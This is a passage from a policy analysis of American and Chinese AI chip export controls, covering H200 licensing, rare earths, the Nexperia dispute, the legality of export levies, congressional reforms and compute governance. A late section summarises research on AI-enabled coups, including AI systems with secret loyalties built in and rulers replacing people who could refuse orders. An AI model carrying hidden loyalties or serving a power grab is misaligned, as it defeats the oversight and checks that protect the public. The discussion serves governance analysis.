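Beijing has been more selective with the stronger H200. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training AI models, according to AsiaOne. Officials wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number BIS had licensed.

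Beijing also limits where the chips can go. Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 H200s, and most of those must stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Chinese companies can still use chips in foreign data centres, but the host country can inspect those sites or shut them down. Beijing's attempt to protect Chinese chipmakers therefore leaves some of its AI companies' best hardware within reach of governments that Washington can pressure.

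### What rare earths won

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers mostly use in small amounts. Dysprosium and terbium, for example, help the magnets in car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines keep their strength when they get hot. China refines about 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, a much larger share than it mines, and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. A new mine elsewhere doesn't help a carmaker much if the ore still has to be refined in China.

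In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Manufacturers ran short within weeks, and Ford stopped making one of its models in Chicago for a week. Foreign buyers complained that Chinese officials wanted sensitive details about their products and customers. The licences thus gave Beijing both powers that Farrell and Newman describe, the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect.

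Withholding rare earths also costs China little, because it earns only a few billion dollars a year from exporting rare-earth magnets. A carmaker that can't get the magnets can lose far more than they cost. Withholding AI chips costs the United States much more, because they are among the most profitable products in the world.

Washington responded in May by restricting chip design software, then lifted the restriction in July in return for magnets. In September BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, expected this "affiliates rule" to cost it about $600 million in revenue over the next year.

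Beijing answered on 9 October with a rule that closely resembled the American de minimis rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would decide case by case on licences for materials used to make advanced chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi in South Korea, and the two sides agreed to suspend the October rule and the affiliates rule for a year.

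Both American restrictions that Beijing got lifted were only weeks old. The older and more important ones, on EUV machines, HBM and Nvidia's best chips, stayed in place. BIS also reportedly held back some new controls during the talks. Rare earths therefore seem to protect China from new American controls better than they help it remove old ones. The H20 and H200 approvals may be exceptions, but Nvidia wanted those more clearly than Beijing did.

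Even that protection has limits. In November 2026 BIS restricted renting chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing could only promise "necessary measures" in response.

### Nexperia, a company with two governments

Nexperia shows what can happen when two states each control part of a company. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred. It makes most of its wafers in Europe but packages about 70% of its products in China.

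Wingtech had been on the US Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule put Nexperia under the same restrictions. American officials had warned the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption. On 30 September, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law from 1952 to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, saying that the company's technology was at risk of leaving Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Zhang and put Wingtech's shares under outside management.

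On 4 October Beijing banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers on three continents soon warned of shortages. After Trump and Xi met, Beijing began to allow exports for civilian use. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force.

Beijing made the Dutch minister back down within two months, but Wingtech did not get the company back. The Dutch state had legal authority over Nexperia's headquarters, while China had physical control of the factory that finished most of its chips. Either government could stop Nexperia from working normally, but needed the other's cooperation to run it. Nexperia's chips are cheap, but carmakers need months to test and approve replacements, which gave Beijing leverage in the meantime.

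The fight has since moved to the courts of both countries:

- Nexperia is asking a Dutch court for $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, Zhang and others. It says they built a competing supply chain in China, according to Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.
- Wingtech and a related company are pursuing their own claim in Guangdong, which they value at about €1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026).
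- On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says that the order has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

Court-appointed officials are looking for investors to take a stake in Nexperia. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the company, but the officials deny that they plan to divide it. If Nexperia's claim about a rival supply chain is true, the Chinese operations have already begun to separate.

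### How fast can China replace its suppliers?

When a government cuts off a foreign customer, it gives that customer a reason to find or build a replacement, which is known as design-out. Once the customer succeeds, the government loses its leverage. China faces the same risk with rare earths, since Washington is now investing in American magnet producers.

China's progress varies greatly from one part of the supply chain to another.

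| Product | What China can make | Foreign comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | Less than the equivalent of 445,000 H200s in 2026, on CNAS's forecast | Google's chips added the equivalent of 2 million H100s in one quarter |
| HBM | Almost none of the world's sales by revenue | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share nearly all of them |
| Immersion DUV machines | About five a year | ASML makes 130 a year |
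| EUV machines | A prototype that has yet to make a chip, and a separate 15-watt light source | ASML's light sources produce several hundred watts |

The H100 and H200 calculate at the same speed, so China's expected output for the whole year is less than a quarter of what Google added in three months. Even with so little output, Chinese companies could supply 90% of the domestic market, as analysts forecast, if few foreign chips are allowed in. The price of an H200 server on China's unofficial market tripled in a year, which suggests that buyers want far more computing power than Chinese factories can provide.

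American controls have sped up China's efforts to design out foreign suppliers. Chinese companies invested more in research after the controls, and local toolmakers won customers that would once have bought only from ASML or Applied Materials. But Beijing set up its first large chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before those controls, so it would have tried to replace foreign suppliers anyway.

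Lifting Washington's controls may also fail to stop design-out. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and H200, Beijing restricted them to protect Chinese chipmakers. This may partly be a lasting effect of earlier controls, since Washington's reversals over the H20 gave Beijing good reason not to let its AI industry depend on American chips.

#### What the controls cost American firms

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter of the ban and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion, according to Nvidia (2025). A year later it forecast no revenue from AI processors for Chinese data centres but had just reported record quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

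Huang's estimate of $50 billion a year would be about $12.5 billion a quarter, or 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has grown by more than five times that amount since the H20 ban, so for now it can fund its research without China. Losing China would matter much more if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips that nobody else wanted.

### Does selling chips preserve American leverage?

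Huang argues that sales to China keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology, while some lawmakers reply that the chips help China develop AI for weapons and intelligence work. ChinaTechNews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips* (2026) gives the lawmakers' fear some support, describing a purchase that a blacklisted university made in October. Both claims can be true, because a chip can make its buyer both more dependent and more capable.

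Reliance gives Washington leverage only if a cut-off would hurt. An H200 keeps working for years after it reaches China, so a ban would stop Chinese companies from adding Nvidia chips but wouldn't take away the ones they have. Rented chips in foreign data centres give Washington much more leverage, because the owner can end access in a day. Yet Washington has licensed sales of the H200 while making it harder for Chinese companies to rent them.

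The longer-lasting dependence comes from CUDA, because Chinese labs that use it can't easily switch to Huawei's chips. Beijing evidently takes this seriously, since it reserves inference for Chinese processors where it can. That gives Chinese chipmakers a large market to improve in, while the labs use the H200 for training, where they need it most. China thus gets much of the benefit of American chips with only some of the dependence.

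Nvidia's argument also depends on sales of American chips replacing sales of Chinese ones. That is unlikely during a shortage, when Huawei can sell everything it makes, so each H200 mostly adds to China's total computing power.

The argument works better for the weaker graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered from Nvidia by the million. These cards can run finished models, so they compete for business that Beijing wants Chinese chipmakers to get, but they are less useful for training better models. If Beijing blocks them too, that will be good evidence that it fears Chinese chipmakers will lose customers to Nvidia.

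The case for withholding chipmaking machines is stronger than the case for withholding chips. China can't make many more AI processors without better lithography equipment and more HBM, and substitutes for both take years to develop. A government that wanted to preserve its leverage could therefore sell some finished chips while withholding the tools to make them, which is roughly what the Trump administration has done.

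Nvidia's argument would be much stronger if Chinese factories could make as many AI chips as Chinese companies wanted, because each sale by an American firm would then take business from Huawei. But Chinese companies could then also do without Nvidia much more easily.

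## Which part of government gains, and what power over AI does it get?

Under current law, the president decides almost alone whether the United States tries to keep its leverage over China by selling chips or by withholding them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president the power to control exports, a power he exercises through the Commerce Department. Congress never voted on the H20 ban, or on the later deals to license H20 sales for 15% of the proceeds and H200 sales for 25%.

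### Why licensing favours the president

Most federal agencies have to consult the public before they issue a rule, and people harmed by a decision can ask a court whether it was arbitrary. The Administrative Procedure Act provides both safeguards, but Congress has largely exempted export controls from it. A company that fails to get a licence can appeal under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, but the appeal goes to the head of the same agency.

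In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, doubted that foreign policy and national security justified an exemption this broad. The year before, Congress had passed a bill that would have allowed courts a limited review of licensing decisions, but President George H. W. Bush blocked it by not signing it.

BIS can also keep most licensing records from the public. In September 2023 a law firm representing YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker, asked for the documents behind the company's addition to the Entity List. Two years later a federal judge found that BIS hadn't properly justified withholding them, according to WorldECR (2025). Congressional committees can get licence records much more easily, which is how Brian Mast could publish the H200 figures.

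Within the executive branch, the president gains more than the Commerce Department. BIS, the Commerce bureau that licenses chip exports, had a policy of presumptively refusing licences for chips like the H200, and it changed the policy after Trump made his deal. The U.S. Code also makes the president responsible for reviewing how departments settle licence disputes. Commerce has more freedom in cases that don't reach the White House. It took months to blacklist Megaspeed while three other departments pressed it to act, which a former BIS official quoted by Mollman considered unusual.

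The trade lawyer Thomas Howell notes in CSIS's *Export Controls* that officials have also used chip controls to raise revenue, pursue industrial policy and bargain over trade. Each extra purpose strengthens the president, who can exchange an export licence for a tariff concession or a factory. A congressional committee usually oversees only one of these purposes.

### Are the 15% and 25% payments lawful?

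The 2018 act forbids BIS from charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that both payments break this rule. The 15% payment is the simpler case, because Nvidia agreed to it in return for H20 licences.

For the H200, the administration relies on a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. Because the government collects the 25% when the chips enter the United States for testing, it can argue that it is taxing an import rather than charging for a licence. The Supreme Court accepted import licence fees under Section 232 in 1976. In February 2026, the Court observed that Section 232 authorises duties when it ruled that another law didn't authorise Trump's broader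 tariffs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) gives arguments for and against the tariff. Supporters can say that it might reach some chips used in the United States, and that a company could avoid it by making its chips there. Opponents can answer that Trump's proclamation exempts nearly every domestic use, and that the chips enter the country only because BIS requires the test. On that view, the administration is "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

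The opponents have the better argument about purpose, because Trump announced the 25% charge as a condition of H200 sales a month before he imposed the tariff. But courts have traditionally given presidents some deference under Section 232, and no court seems to have interpreted the ban on licence fees, so the outcome is hard to predict.

Congress also can't remove the Constitution's ban on export taxes. Under this Export Clause, the Supreme Court has struck down not only taxes on exports but also taxes on activities closely tied to exporting, such as insuring a shipment. The Court allows user fees that roughly match the cost of a government service. The 25% tariff doesn't look like a user fee, because it rises with the chip's value while the cost of a laboratory test does not.

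The H20 payment looks more like a forbidden fee, but it may fall outside the Export Clause because the chips went to China without passing through the United States. Routing the H200 through American customs makes the charge look more like an import tariff, but it also makes the chips exports from the United States, which strengthens the constitutional case against the charge.

The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *My New Bulwark Article on Trump's Unconstitutional Export Tax* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that Nvidia's consent doesn't make the tax constitutional either. If consent were enough, he says, the government could demand extra taxes in return for almost any discretionary decision, including police protection.

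### Who could take the government to court?

A federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing, meaning a concrete injury that the government caused and that a ruling could remedy. Nvidia and AMD have the most obvious claim to standing, but if they won, officials could stop issuing licences, a risk that the importers who defeated Trump's broader tariffs did not face.

Dong suggests many other possible plaintiffs. American cloud companies could lose Chinese customers who buy chips instead of renting them, and American AI labs could face stronger Chinese competitors. These injuries would come from the licences rather than the payments, so the companies would have to persuade a court that officials would have refused the licences without the money. Trump's remarks support that claim, but his officials have also defended chip sales as a way to keep Chinese developers reliant on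 American technology.

American chip buyers might claim that producing H200s for China delays their orders. Howell weakens this claim for buyers of Nvidia's newest processors, Vera Rubin, which use a different TSMC process and type of packaging from the H200. Buyers of the older Blackwell chips would have a better case, because CNAS found that those chips share the H200's process and packaging.

A state could also sue over lost tax revenue. If the tariff reduced Nvidia's profit by $600 million, and California would have taxed a tenth of that amount (a share invented for illustration) at its corporate rate of 8.84%, the state would lose about $5 million. That might be enough for standing, but the state would have to show that Nvidia hadn't passed the cost on to its Chinese customers.

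In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service described a related lawsuit in which two Nvidia shareholders asked a Delaware court for company records but did not ask it to end the arrangement. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, so a plaintiff would find it harder to prove a continuing injury. The courts may never decide whether the payments are lawful, which leaves Congress as the main check.

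### What Congress is trying to take back

In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Lawmakers and advocates said in November that the revelations about Jensen Huang had made new chip laws more likely (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the final bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

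House Republicans published their text a few days later. It would require Commerce to refuse licences for the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026). It would also write into law BIS's existing cap on sales of weaker chips to China.

The table combines these provisions with Faisal's account of the three measures. The MATCH Act is the least certain, because one senator expected it to be delayed until 2027.

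| Measure | What the president would lose | What the president would keep |
|---|---|---|
| An 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips for China | The power to license them | The power to license them once the ban ends |
| The cap on weaker chips | The power to raise it | The choice of buyers, and the power to refuse them all |
| A 30-day review of other advanced chip licences | Some speed and secrecy | The power to veto a resolution blocking a licence |
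| The Chip Security Act | The option of not tracking exported chips | Control over the detailed rules |
| The MATCH Act | The option of sparing allied toolmakers | Decisions on who may service restricted machines in China |

Congress would mostly be writing the administration's existing policy into law. A press release published as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes the act as codifying Trump's restrictions. The president could still tighten controls at will but would need Congress to relax them, so he would have less to offer Beijing in trade talks. If the ban became law at the end of 2026, it would expire in mid-2028, about half a year before Trump leaves office.

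The 30-day review would give Congress only limited power to block a licence. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares the review with the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, but the president could veto the resolution, and 34 senators could sustain the veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

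The Congressional Research Service describes the House bill differently, as a ban on certain licences unless Congress approves them. That would transfer far more power to Congress, because a licence would fail if Congress did nothing. But the sponsor's summary, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, describes a power for Congress to disapprove licences.

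Congress also controls the Commerce Department's budget. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that oversees it, has said he is prepared to withhold money over the Megaspeed case. But if the cuts reached BIS, it would have fewer people to catch smugglers. Other lawmakers have suggested taking export controls away from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Another department might enforce them more strictly, but it would still answer to the president.

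### What can control over chips make an AI developer do?

Cutting off an AI developer's supply of new chips harms it gradually, because the chips it already has keep running. Suppose two labs each have a million chips and plan to double that number every year (both figures are invented). If a government cuts off one of them, that lab still has a million chips a year later and can keep training models and serving customers, but its rival has two million by then and four million a year after that. Meanwhile, the first lab has time to find other suppliers or make its software more efficient.

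A chip licence gives a government very little control over what existing AI systems do. BIS can demand promises about who will use the chips, and it can refuse the next order if a buyer breaks those promises. It can't use a licence to make a running model refuse a request, favour a politician or shut down. Those actions require control of the model or the data centre, which usually belong to the developer or a cloud company. Location checks don't change this, since they reveal where a chip is and not what it is calculating.

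An American developer doesn't need an export licence to buy chips for use at home, so BIS can't block the purchase by refusing one. A president could still affect the developer's supply by ending the tariff exemption for American data centres, though that would hurt its competitors too. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, has let presidents make companies fill defence orders first. Officials could also quietly ask Nvidia, which needs their goodwill, to delay a delivery.

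Other laws reach an American developer much more directly. Its staff, models and data centres are usually in the United States, where Congress can regulate them and courts can enforce orders. The government can also pressure the developer through contracts and investigations. The developer can challenge the government in court, using constitutional rights that a foreign company abroad mostly lacks.

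Washington can easily refuse chips to a foreign developer, but it can't send inspectors into the data centre without the host country's permission. It has more control if the developer rents computing power from an American company. Dong reported in January 2026 that ByteDance trained models on Oracle's cloud services in the United States and ran them on Amazon's cloud. An order to Oracle or Amazon could take away computing power ByteDance was already using, while refusing a licence could only stop it from getting more. Even after such an order, ByteDance could move a trained model to other chips if it had kept a copy.

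### Chips as a check on AI developers

Researchers who study compute governance, the use of computing power to regulate AI, have mostly treated chips as a way to restrain developers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued that chips suit this purpose because large data centres are easy to detect, suppliers can exclude buyers, regulators can count chips, and only a few companies make them. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

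"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" describes how a government could use control over AI chips to see who is able to train powerful models, steer chips towards uses it wants to encourage, and enforce rules by limiting access. The paper also discusses requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, so that nobody could authorise it alone. It warns that badly designed controls could invade privacy and centralise power.

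That work appeared when a model's abilities depended mainly on how much computing power its developer used to train it. Developers have since found that models often do better if they spend longer reasoning about each question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this makes limits based on training less useful. It also makes freely downloadable models less important, because getting the best results from them takes a lot of computing power.

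If Ord is right, control over chips also affects how many capable AI systems a developer can run at once, which makes cutting off supply more effective. But a lab can still use the chips it has for its most important work, and a small group with a harmful purpose may not need many chips.

American chip controls mostly lack the safeguards that Sastry and colleagues had in mind. One agency grants the licences, the public sees few records, and courts rarely review the agency's decisions. The 30-day review would give Congress a say, but the president could usually overrule Congress.

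### Chips as a route to power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a ruler might no longer need their cooperation.

They identify three main dangers. A leader might deploy AI systems loyal to that leader personally, someone might build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a small group might have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

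Control over chips matters most when it is used to give one lab exclusive access to new supply. Suppose three labs each have a million chips, and suppliers make three million more in a year (invented figures). If the labs share the new chips equally, each ends the year with two million. If a government or a supplier sends them all to one lab, that lab ends up with four million and the others have one million each. It could run four times as many AI systems as either competitor, and perhaps its models would also be better.

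That would be a large advantage, but it would take months to build and be hard to hide. The other labs would notice that their deliveries had stopped, and they could use their own AI systems to look for signs of misuse. Spreading chips among several labs is therefore a useful protection, but it does little against secret loyalties, which someone could build into a model without extra chips.

People who want to slow AI down face a problem, because the strong control over chips that a government needs to stop a reckless lab would also let it favour a lab loyal to the president. Requiring Congress or an independent body to approve such decisions would reduce this risk but also slow an emergency cut-off.

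### A dominant president, a dominant company or an alliance

A president could use chip controls to extract money from companies and to punish foreign developers. Dominating AI at home would take much more than chip controls, because export licences don't control American labs' existing models. The labs could also sue without risking a licence to sell to China, which makes them harder to pressure than Nvidia was over its H20 chip.

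Nvidia could try to dominate AI by deciding which labs grow. It already influences this through its chip deliveries and guarantees, but its largest customers have their own chips, competition authorities could intervene, and the government can restrict its exports. Google is better placed because it designs its own chips, owns data centres and builds leading models, but it still needs TSMC's factories and is also subject to American law. A company would probably need the government's help, or at least its tolerance, to turn a lead in AI into political power.

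An alliance between a president and a company is the most dangerous of the three, because each can protect the other from the usual checks. The president can approve the company's exports and discourage antitrust cases. The company can give favoured labs priority and keep quiet about what officials asked for. During a shortage, rival labs can't easily buy chips elsewhere. The company also has little reason to sue over a questionable levy it pays if it benefits from the deal.

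The H20 and H200 deals had some of these features. Nvidia and the government both stood to gain, and the companies with the clearest right to sue didn't want to. But the deals concerned sales to China, not which American lab would lead. The sums were also small, and the money went to the Treasury, where the president generally can't spend it without Congress's approval.

This arrangement also proved fragile. Beijing kept most of the chips out, a scandal made Huang's access to Trump a liability, and Congress moved to limit future deals. A president's alliance with a company that also built leading AI models could be much harder to break, because the company could offer the president control over AI systems already in use. Congress would have to learn of such a deal early to stop it. In the H200 case, the number of chips BIS had approved became public only in November 2026, at least six months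 after the approvals began.
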